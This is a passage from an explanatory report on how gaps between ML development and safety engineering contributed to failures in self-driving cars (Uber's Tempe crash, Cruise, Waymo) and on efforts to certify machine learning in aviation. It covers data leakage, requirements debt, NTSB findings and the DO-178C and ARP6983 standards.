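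Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training, which makes the test score too high. This can easily happen by accident with video from cars. Suppose developers have 100 ten-second clips, each from a different street, recorded at 10 frames per second. They shuffle the resulting 10,000 images, then put 70% in the training set and 30% in the test set.

Take a test image from the middle of a clip. The frames just before and after it look almost the same, because a car at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. The chance that both of these frames also landed in the test set is

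0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09,

so about 91% of such test images have a near twin in the training set. The chance that the training set contains no frame from within half a second on either side is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

The model can now do well by memorizing streets. If it is right 99% of the time on streets it has seen and 80% on new ones, this test will give a score of about 99%. If the developers had instead kept 30 whole clips out of training and tested on those, the score would have been about 80%, with an error rate 20 times as high.

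Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, found engineers who had made this mistake. They interviewed ten people from two teams at one carmaker, one working on perception of the road and the other on perception inside the cabin. Two designed systems, six built or tested models and datasets, and two verified the resulting functions. One ML engineer had pooled images from different vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. All six people who worked on models and data had encountered data leakage, some of them in personal or academic projects. The designers and verification engineers could not recall a specific case from their own work.

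When asked to define leakage, people in every role said much the same thing, that identical or very similar data appear on both sides of the split. They differed over how to prevent it. The ML engineers wanted rules for splitting data by time and place, and automatic searches for near-identical images. The designers and verification engineers wanted data that represent every scenario the car might encounter.

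Each side asked for something necessary, but a dataset can meet one request without meeting the other. In the table, rain at night is the example of a scenario that matters.

| How developers chose the test images | Does the dataset include rainy nights? | What a high score is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames from all clips | No | Almost nothing beyond a good memory for sunny streets |
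| Random frames from all clips | Yes | A good memory for particular streets, wet and dry |
| Whole clips kept out of training | No | Good performance on new streets in sunshine |
| Whole clips kept out of training | Yes | Good performance on new streets in both conditions |

An ML engineer who checks only for leakage could approve the third row, and a verification engineer who checks only for coverage could approve the second, both while following good practice in their own professions.

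The two demands can also conflict. Suppose the carmaker has a single clip of a child running into the road in snow. If the clip is used for training, nobody can test the model on that scenario, but if it is kept for testing, the model never learns from it. Putting the scenario in both sets would require splitting the clip, which causes leakage. The remedy is to film more children in snow, preferably using actors on a closed road, which takes time and money.

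Something similar happened at the carmaker. One participant had deliberately allowed leakage in a pilot study because there was too little data, and the company never released that model. An ML engineer reported that a model did surprisingly well in scenarios where the team had few examples and expected poor results. Hazard analyses often single out rare scenarios, so a safety engineer who received such a score without knowing how it was obtained could conclude that the most worrying cases were under control.

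One system designer said that leakage was not part of the job because it arises only later, when others build the model. This is a misunderstanding, because early requirements can also lead to leakage. The designers wanted to require early on that the data cover all scenarios. If that requirement does not mention keeping the test data separate, it encourages an ML developer to split the snow clip between the training and test data.

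Babu and colleagues conclude that roles shape how people understand leakage. That seems right, but the design and verification view comes from four people, and the groups' views overlapped. For example, a verification engineer agreed with an ML engineer that leakage can start anywhere between collecting the data and training the model. Another ML engineer and a verification engineer both treated a score that looks too good as a warning sign.

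Participants who had met leakage at work said they had caught it in feasibility studies or pilots, long before production. The researchers take this as a sign that the company's controls work once a system moves towards integration. This is weak evidence, because people can report only the leaks they noticed. The verification engineers, who would be among the last able to find a leak, had no examples.

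### Requirements that fall behind the model

Requirements debt is the backlog that builds up when developers change a system without updating its written requirements. Suppose the requirements for a car say that it must detect pedestrians within 80 metres. The ML developers retrain the network so that it also predicts where each person will walk, and the braking software starts to use the predictions. Nobody has written down how accurate the predictions must be, so the verification engineers have nothing to test them against, and the car still passes every existing test. The hazard analysis still covers the car failing to detect a pedestrian, but not the car detecting one and wrongly predicting that they will stop at the kerb.

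For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, for about an hour each. They distinguish several forms of requirements debt, including "semantic drift" (a difference between the written requirement and the model's behaviour), validation backlog (missing tests) and safety assurance lag (such as an outdated hazard analysis).

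Two of the interviewees described accuracy in ways that would lead to different decisions. An ML engineer said the main requirement for a new version was that any loss of performance be justified by a gain elsewhere that might matter more. A solution architect said you calculate accuracy for all scenarios and then take the worst result.

The ML engineer's rule is sensible if someone who knows the hazards decides which gains matter more. Without that person, the team could release an update that makes the detector better at detecting ordinary pedestrians but worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Average accuracy and the risk of a collision could then both rise, as in the earlier example of five missed frames. The architect's rule would stop this update if someone had listed unfamiliar pedestrians as a scenario.

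Saeeda and Abraham attribute the debt mainly to the fact that teams can retrain a model faster than they can revise requirements and repeat the checks. They also mention unclear ownership and late communication. If they are right, an ML developer may know exactly why the safety engineer needs a new hazard analysis and still release the update before the analysis is done.

The evidence for the individual kinds of debt is limited. The researchers asked about changing requirements and derived the idea of debt from the answers. For safety assurance lag, they quote a software engineer who said that risk analyses give different scores as tools and methods change, which does support it. But the interviewee quoted on changing safety standards only explains what one standard is about, and the one quoted on outdated verification is speculating about quantum computers. The paper also gets some safety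 terminology wrong. It lists ISO 21448 and "SOTIF" as separate standards, but SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of ISO 21448. It also says that ISO 21448 deals with functional safety in non-critical situations, but the standard is not about functional safety and isn't limited to non-critical situations.

The problem becomes more serious if a car's software keeps learning after the car is sold. In a University of Melbourne study presented at the ITS Australia Summit (2023), international regulators and industry experts discussed how to assure such systems. They strongly supported requiring developers to produce a safety case and operators to keep a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use. They also supported letting the software change within limits a regulator had already approved, but disagreed about whether a person should oversee each change.

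The experts saw two obstacles to this scheme. First, regulators might not be able to build up and keep enough knowledge of the technology. This is another expertise gap, which hiring and training could narrow. Second, the approved limits may be hard to state clearly enough. Better-informed regulators would still face this problem, which resembles the old difficulty of specifying what a pedestrian is.

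### Whom the researchers asked

The interview studies contain very few safety specialists. The table counts people whose listed job or field of experience is safety.

| Study | Date | People interviewed | Safety specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habibullah and colleagues | Interviews 2021–22 | 19 | 1 |
| Heyn and colleagues | Published 2023 | 10 | 2 |
| Saeeda and colleagues (both papers) | Interviews 2024–25 | 20 | 0 |
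| Saeeda and Abraham | Interviews 2025 | 16 | 0 |
| Babu and colleagues | Published 2026 | 10 | 0 |

That makes 3 out of 75. The true number may be slightly higher, since Habibullah and colleagues also interviewed a compliance officer, and Saeeda and colleagues write that their experts included developers of safety standards, though they list nobody with that title. Even so, these studies mostly record how ML developers, data specialists and systems engineers see the problem. We can learn little from them about how safety engineers misread ML or whether they join projects too late, as some respondents complained in Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey.

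The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg wrote or co-wrote every study in the table, and Eric Knauss of Gothenburg is an author of the first three. The studies drew on the same regional industry, so some people may have taken part in more than one. Several report that engineers struggle to specify data, which is good evidence about firms around Gothenburg but weaker evidence about firms in Detroit or Shenzhen. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how companies test automated driving, covers a wider area, with nine interviewees at nine companies in six countries, including China. But with only one person from each company, it can't compare what colleagues on the same project believe.

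That comparison matters because people often don't notice their own misunderstandings. An engineer who wrongly thinks that "validation" means the same thing to everyone will not mention the difference in an interview. Babu and colleagues came closest to a suitable design by asking people in different roles within two teams the same questions. Habibullah and colleagues used group interviews, which let participants correct each other but may discourage them from admitting confusion in front of a manager.

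None of the studies measured whether misunderstandings led to missed hazards, late releases or accidents. Carmakers probably have records that would help. They could count how many of the serious defects found late in a project began with a requirement that two teams read differently, how many with a check skipped to save time, and how many with a question that nobody knew how to answer.

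## What do self-driving accidents reveal about missing safety expertise?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The interviews at carmakers recorded misunderstandings but couldn't link them to any harm. An accident investigation starts with the harm and works back to the decisions behind it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed a self-driving test vehicle's crash with a pedestrian in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

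### The last six seconds

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions.

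| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
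| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later it no longer could.

The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when this second began. After the second ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*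 places the alert at the start of the second, but according to the NTSB's data it came at the end.) The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Without the one-second delay, the car would still have crashed at somewhat over 30 mph, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. Braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the 7 m/s² maximum that Uber allowed, and only 1.2 seconds remained. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s² each second, which shortens the build-up to 0.35 seconds and would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Uber's software needed to recognise the danger earlier to avoid the collision.

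### Which mistakes could a hazard analysis have caught?

Most of the decisions that contributed to the crash were open to questions that require no knowledge of machine learning.

| Uber's decision | Question that would have exposed the danger | Who could have answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Give pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Do people cross there? | Any operator who drove the route |
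| Use one operator instead of two | What if the operator looks away? | A specialist in how people supervise machines |
| Switch off Volvo's automatic brake | What else stops the car if Uber's software fails? | A safety engineer |
| Suppress emergency braking for a second | How many alarms are false, and what happens when one is real? | An ML developer and a safety engineer together |
| Discard an object's history when its label changes | How often does the label of one object change? | An ML developer |

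Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. One part of the company trained operators for this hazard with motorised dummies, while another had left it out of the software's list of goals. A hazard analysis of the whole system should have exposed this mismatch.

The software could predict from a person's movement that they would cross outside a crosswalk, provided that it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's statement that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians is therefore slightly too strong. IEEE Spectrum reports that the software could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's report can be read that way, but the report's detailed description of the software doesn't support that reading.

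Decades of research in aviation and industry had already found that people are poor at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. Uber nevertheless moved from two operators to one in autumn 2017, and its emergency design depended on that person reacting. Volvo's own brake could have been a further safeguard. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. With the brake active, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real brake might have done worse.

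Uber suppressed the brake in response to a real hazard, the ghost braking that SMIRK's team also worried about. Its engineers explained their reasoning in an email that Business Insider obtained for a November 2018 investigation. They had analysed the risk that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, but they dealt with the risk of not braking by assuming that the operator would already have reacted to any real threat. The NTSB accepts that a brief suppression can be reasonable in experimental software, but criticises its combination with a rule against braking merely to make a crash less severe.

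The discarded history is the best candidate for a true expertise gap. A safety engineer would probably ask what happens if the software mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle, and might be reassured to hear that the car also avoids vehicles. To find the problem, the engineer would have to know that a classifier can change its answer several times in three seconds, perhaps because a person pushing a bicycle resembles more than one category. An ML developer would know this but might regard it as an accuracy problem to fix in the next version. A standard accuracy score would not reveal the danger either, because ten frames with the same wrong label score as badly as ten frames with alternating wrong labels. Only the alternating labels repeatedly erased the record of Herzberg's path.

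Keeping the history might not have been enough. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", and the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It had some history by then, but it had also assigned her the goal it gave to bicycles. Somebody therefore had to see how the classifier, the tracking and the list of goals worked together, and each could look reasonable when reviewed alone.

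### The safety staff Uber had

The Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. According to the NTSB, the head of operations also had this duty but had no experience in safety management.

The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document for the investigation, mentions "a technical System Safety team" at Uber but doesn't describe what the team had reviewed. The team may never have seen the tracking design, or may have seen it without grasping how unstable the labels were. It may also have objected and lost the argument. Of these possibilities, only a failure to grasp the instability would be an expertise gap that joint training could close.

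The NTSB mainly found a lack of expertise in safety management, which includes operational risk, fatigue and the supervision of drivers. An experienced safety manager would probably have fought to keep the second operator and insisted on regular checks of the in-car video, but might never have asked what happens to an object's history when its label changes.

After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management, and hired an aviation safety specialist to run operational safety. It made the operational safety team independent of the people who developed and tested the software. Uber also formed a team of system engineers and testers to improve the link between development and testing. It went back to having two operators in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

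The engineers changed the software so that it kept an object's history, could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere and no longer suppressed emergency braking. When Uber replayed the crash with software from September 2018, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But this was the company's own simulation, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version contained other changes. Uber had also planned some technical changes before the crash. The simulation is good evidence that the problem was solvable, but not that the new safety staff solved it.

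Uber's organisation was slower to change than its software. The company resumed testing after nine months, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, but expected to need four or five years to fully introduce its new safety management system. Outside reviewers commissioned by Uber had warned that a safety culture doesn't appear fully formed after a disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018).

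### Did Uber not know, or not act?

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Visual Expert, a consultant's website, calls the choice of probable cause "highly surprising" given the NTSB's other findings.

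Weak safety culture is a serious alternative explanation to the expertise gap. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman describes a strong safety culture as one where everybody has an incentive to report problems and good reason to believe that managers will act. A company can have all the expertise it needs and still lack such a culture. To distinguish between the two explanations, it helps to ask whether anyone at Uber already knew about the danger behind each of the company's failings.

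Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used video from its cars to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, then dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Yet it seldom checked the video unless somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the fatal March 2018 crash. During the same period, Uber removed the second person from its test cars, who might have noticed a colleague watching television. It told investigators that this let it put more cars on the road and that a new tablet had made the job simple enough for one person.

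Managers had also received a direct warning. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, emailed executives five days before the crash. Miller wrote that some backup drivers seemed poorly vetted or trained and that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". That rate seems inconsistent with Uber's records, which list 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over 18 months, 33 of them caused by another vehicle hitting the test car. Miller may have counted minor damage and accidents under manual control. But his warning about drivers did not depend on that count, and although Uber probably could not have made large reforms in five days, it could have grounded the cars.

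The Volvo brake also looks like a matter of priorities. Before the crash, both companies regarded it as incompatible with Uber's system, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to prioritize conflicting brake commands. By the time testing resumed, Uber had changed its radar frequency and the two companies had agreed which command would take priority. These changes may have taken hard work, but they did not require a scientific discovery.

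Business Insider's sources describe strong pressure to impress Uber's new chief executive with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration. Two days later, the engineers sent their email about turning off emergency manoeuvres. The timing suggests a connection, and a car that brakes less gives a smoother ride. But the engineers gave safety as their reason, and the accounts of other motives come mostly from anonymous employees, some of whom disliked their managers. The engineers could have believed their safety argument and also found it convenient for the demonstration.

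The same employees described gaps in knowledge, though not mainly between ML developers and safety engineers. One engineer said that teams did not know which features other teams had disabled, and that the unit's leader understood hardware but did not know enough to choose between software options. Better communication might have helped with both problems, but a hazard analysis course for ML developers would not have directly addressed either.

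Nobody outside Uber had to examine the design, though a competent reviewer might have asked about jaywalkers even if Uber's managers did not want to. Arizona let companies test without applying for permission, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice. Federal regulators invited developers to submit safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

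On this evidence, Uber failed to supervise its operators mostly because it did not act on what it knew. The tracking software could well have suffered from a lack of shared expertise, but no one has published what its developers and the System Safety team said to each other. We also can't infer from the crash how much safety staff reduce risk in general, because the NTSB investigated a company that had killed someone and did not compare its staffing with that of its rivals. Some rivals may have had equally few safety specialists and avoided a fatal crash by luck.

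### Cruise and the rule to pull over

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, an opinionated article in the trucking press, describes what followed. The taxi braked hard, ran over the woman and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath. The taxi then followed an instruction to pull over after a collision, accelerating to 7 mph and dragging her 20 feet.

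Pulling over is usually sensible, since a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is dangerous when someone is under the car. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, to look for actions like this, which are safe in one situation and harmful in another even though no part has failed. They would ask when carrying out the command "pull over" could hurt somebody, a question a paramedic could have answered.

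Making the car recognise the situation is harder. According to FreightWaves' summary of their analysis, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University concluded that the taxi lost track of the woman after the impact, that its programming kept it from recognising that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit, and that it had several chances to avoid striking her. As in Tempe, the software had detected a person and then failed to use what its sensors had recorded. But an engineer who had identified the hazard could have addressed it without a perfect detector, by making the car stay where it was after any collision with a person until a human had checked underneath, though this would block a lane.

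The case is evidence that a safeguard was missing or ineffective, but it doesn't show why. Cruise's safety engineers may have overlooked the situation, or they may have considered it too rare to justify a safeguard that would keep taxis stopped more often. Stopped cars also carried risk, and San Francisco's fire chief had already complained about robotaxis that froze at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to Cruise's hazard analysis and the discussions around it.

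Cruise's conduct after the crash is easier to interpret. It sent federal regulators reports that left out the dragging, and in November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. People don't need training in ML or safety engineering to know that an accident report should mention the dragging. A few months before the crash, as Koopman notes, Cruise had declared on its website that "safety is what matters most". The false report is strong evidence of dishonesty, but it came after the crash, so it cannot explain the design of the pull-over rule.

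### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In a December 2025 letter, the school district in Austin, Texas, told the robotaxi company Waymo that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses at least 19 times since the school year began. FreightWaves describes one car that slowed down, then drove on while a child was still in the road. Five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo also issued a recall.

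The failure lay in the repair, or in the testing that should have shown whether it worked. Waymo probably knew about the hazard, since the danger is the reason for the law, and the company was evidently aware of it by the time it tried to correct the cars' behaviour.

One hypothesis is that explicit traffic rules are harder to validate in a system that has learned to drive from examples. Developers would have to retrain the model on more examples of buses and could not test the new requirement separately, as with the added pictures of wheelchair users. An ML developer could see better results on the new examples and consider the problem fixed, while a safety engineer would want to know how the car handles buses on hills, behind parked lorries or with a child still at the kerb.

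The hypothesis fits the repeated failures, but so does an ordinary programming error. If the car that slowed and then drove on had detected the bus, it may have wrongly decided when it could proceed. Either a trained model or a badly written rule could have produced that decision. To test the hypothesis, investigators would have to identify which component failed and compare the tests Waymo ran before and after the update.

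The figures are not enough to judge the update either, because the school district's count doesn't include the buses for which Waymo's cars stopped correctly. If all the other violations came before the update, there were 14 before and five after. This would be an improvement if the cars met as many stopped buses after the update as before. If they met only about a third as many, the update made almost no difference.

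According to Waymo's own data, reported by FreightWaves, its taxis have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. The school district's complaint can also be accurate, because a good average can hide a rare failure. Koopman argues that companies should meet separate requirements for such cases, including one for how often a car breaks traffic rules when no crash results. Under such a requirement, Waymo would have had to show that its cars stopped for buses, whatever their overall injury rate.

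## How have aviation certifiers and ML developers tried to reach common rules?

Nobody outside Uber had to examine its software before its test cars drove on public roads. In aviation, a regulator has to approve the design of a passenger aircraft, including its software, before an airline can fly it. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Both rely on certifiers, specialists who judge whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the rules. An ML developer who wants to put a neural network in a cockpit therefore has to persuade a safety specialist who can refuse approval.

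### What a certifier expects

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in 2011. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes how a safety assessment gives each piece of software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines which objectives the developers must meet and how independent the checks must be.

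At the higher levels, these objectives form a chain. Engineers break high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code. They record every link in both directions, so a certifier can pick any line of code and find the requirement it implements and the test that covers it.

Engineers also measure code coverage, because code that no test has run may do something nobody asked for. Suppose a program raises the wing spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle. Under the strictest measure, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

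According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure in software certified under DO-178. That claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, much as its designers had specified. DO-178C is used to check that software meets its requirements, while other standards deal with whether those requirements are safe.

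### Where a trained network breaks the chain

Dmitriev and colleagues compared these objectives with how developers build a neural network. Most of the problems come from the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Link in the chain | Conventional software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| From high-level to low-level requirements | Engineers write the detailed requirements | Training on examples takes their place |
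| From requirements to code | Each piece of code serves a known requirement | The code is simple arithmetic, and nobody can match the weights to particular functions |
| Review | A colleague reads the design and looks for errors | Nobody can find errors by reading the weights |
| From tests to low-level requirements | Each requirement has a test | Nobody can tell which parts of the learned behaviour the tests have covered |
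| From tests to code | Code that never ran may reveal an unwanted function | A single input can run all the code |

Developers cannot practically treat the weights as a settings file, which can change what a program does without any change to its code. They would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, which is practical for a short table of settings but not for millions of weights.

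Could enough testing make up for the missing links? *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector for landing aircraft, rated level C, with a target failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach. If a detector fails with probability *p* on each approach, and approaches are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the detector meets the target, engineers need enough failure-free approaches to bring this chance down to 5%:

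(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 30,000.

Testing on that scale is expensive but possible, especially if simulated approaches count. But the usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. By the same formula, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Conventional level A software couldn't pass such a test either. Certifiers accept it because of the traces, reviews and coverage measurements, which a trained network lacks. This obstacle is technical and would remain even if every certifier were an expert in ML.

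### Bringing the two professions together

As early as June 2020, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute, an industry research cooperative, released a study whose "fundamental certification questions" included how to establish that training data are correct and complete, and when a model needs retraining (AVSI, 2020).

DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, tried to answer such questions by having data scientists, academic researchers and specialists in safety and certification work together. Its core team of about 60 was based in Toulouse and Québec. A certification workgroup brought in engineers from companies such as Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway SNCF, and data scientists and mathematicians from the core team joined its meetings.

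The workgroup's white paper, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, argues that new certification practices must take root in ML itself, with the support of data scientists. It names seven main challenges:

- estimating the probability of failure;
- resilience, or how the system copes when something goes wrong;
- specifying what the model should do;
- the quality and representativeness of the data;
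- explainability;
- robustness;
- verification.

The group also had to handle two meanings of "error". To a safety engineer, an error is a more or less direct cause of a system failure, while in ML theory it is a distance between the function the developers want and the one they get. That distance arises partly because the chosen type of model cannot represent the right function, partly because the training data are only a sample, and partly because training stops at an imperfect solution. A model can therefore have a large error in the ML sense even if nobody made a mistake. Delseny and colleagues kept both meanings and used footnotes to mark where the ML one applied.

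DEEL's members say that working closely together gave researchers more precise questions, aimed directly at certification objectives. This is their own assessment, and nobody compared them with a team that worked apart. But some members also joined the committee that was to write the rules, so their work could influence certification practice.

That committee combines two groups, G-34 of the American standards body SAE International and WG-114 of its European counterpart EUROCAE. It dates from 2019 and includes companies, regulators and universities. Its original remit called for a statement of concerns within six months, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. The committee took almost two years, publishing the statement in April 2021.

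The committee did not publish a shared taxonomy of AI terms until December 2024. David Alexander, an SAE director, called "talking the same language" an essential step (EUROCAE, 2024). According to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), the 25-page document is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations. Four months later, SAE closed its first ballot on a draft of the full standard. The committee must therefore have written much of the standard before it published the taxonomy, although members could have been using drafts of the taxonomy for years.

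### The process in the draft standard

The standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes its central idea, the "ML constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. Engineers treat the constituent as a single unit with its own requirements and evidence. System engineers used to pass work straight to software and hardware engineers, and the constituent adds a stage between them.

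The committee defines processes rather than job titles. The last column below is therefore an inference about whose knowledge each step needs most.

| Step | What it produces | Main expertise |
|---|---|---|
| System and safety assessment | An assurance level and safety requirements | Safety engineers |
| Constituent requirements and architecture | A statement of what the constituent must do, and its structure | Both professions |
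| Data management | Quality criteria, and training, validation and test datasets | ML developers, with safety engineers for rare conditions |
| Model design | A trained model | ML developers |
| Validation | Evidence that the requirements are correct and complete | Safety and system engineers |
| Verification | Evidence that the data, data processing and model meet their requirements | Both professions |
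| Implementation | The model on aircraft hardware, with evidence that it still performs as trained | Software and hardware engineers |

"Validation" appears twice, in the ML developer's sense under data management and in the safety engineer's sense two rows later. Both uses remain after five years of joint work, though they occur in separate steps of the process.

The first edition of the standard covers only models that developers train in advance on labelled data and then freeze. It leaves out information security and human factors. A team must still analyse the hazards of the whole function first. If the result is level A or B, the team cannot use the standard, which goes no higher than level C.

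SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, justifies the committee's approach on the grounds that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds". A safety engineer has reason to doubt this, because in the earlier example of five missed frames, two detectors with almost the same accuracy differed in risk by a factor of millions. The committee does require engineers to set the thresholds at system level, which helps if they set separate thresholds for dangerous situations.

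The standard is also late. In December 2024, SAE expected the committee to finish it in 2025. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. By August 2025, when EUROCAE opened its own consultation, the target had moved to June 2026. As of December 2026, ED-324 is still a draft, with a target date of 31 December. EUROCAE plans to publish the use-case report, which should help engineers apply the standard, in June 2027.

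### A sign reader for taxiing aircraft

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, gives a detailed example of what existing rules allow. The three researchers, two in Munich and one at NASA's Ames Research Center, designed a hypothetical system that uses a camera and a neural network to read the signs beside runways and taxiways, and they considered three versions of it.

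| Version | What it does | Level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | D | The researchers concluded that it can meet every objective |
| Safety monitor | Warns the pilot, then brakes if there is no reaction | C | A later design with two networks |
| Autonomy | Uses the signs to steer an aircraft with no pilot | B or A | Left to future work |

The researchers considered 11 development and verification objectives at level D and met most of them with written requirements, peer review and tests. They left out a few, such as loading the program onto the aircraft's computer, because conventional methods can handle those. The broken links caused no problem because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the network passes without anyone having to look inside it.

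No regulator has ruled on the system, so this is the designers' own assessment. An ML developer would probably object to several of their tests. The team generated about 1,000 simulator images, with signs seen from varying positions, selected 500, and shuffled them before splitting them into training and test sets. Some test images therefore probably showed signs that the network had already seen, a kind of data leakage that engineers at one carmaker also described.

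When the network did worse than expected on the test images, the team studied the failures, corrected the data, retrained the network and tested again. Software engineers consider this good practice, since a fixed program should pass the test it failed. But once a test set has guided training, ML developers no longer consider it a fair measure of performance on new images.

The only real photographs were about 50 frames from online videos. Even a perfect score on 50 independent images would be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%, which is above the 5% the requirements allow. The researchers acknowledge that they wanted to demonstrate the concept rather than test exhaustively.

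They also required a "precision" of at least 95%, calculated by dividing the number of correct detections by the number of signs present. ML developers call this recall and use "precision" for the share of reported signs that are real. A network could therefore meet the requirement while also reporting signs that don't exist, though a separate set of tests did include images without signs. A certifier who checked only the 11 objectives could still approve the system without noticing any of these weaknesses.

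The level C version in *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network with a different design, which a different person developed using images from a different simulator. A monitor compares the two networks and blocks the output if they disagree about the kind of sign or its position. The researchers argue that each network then needs to meet only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

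The argument depends on the networks making different mistakes. However, both datasets follow the same list of required airports, weather, distances and times of day, so a condition missing from the list, such as night, could be missing from both. The team also set the monitor's tolerance so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. This limits interruptions but not how often both networks make the same dangerous mistake.

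The autonomous version would need a different definition of success. In the level D tests, the network passes if it reports nothing when a sign is hard to see, because the pilot can still look out of the window. An aircraft with no pilot could roll onto a runway in use if it misses a sign.

### What the FAA accepted, and how EASA differs

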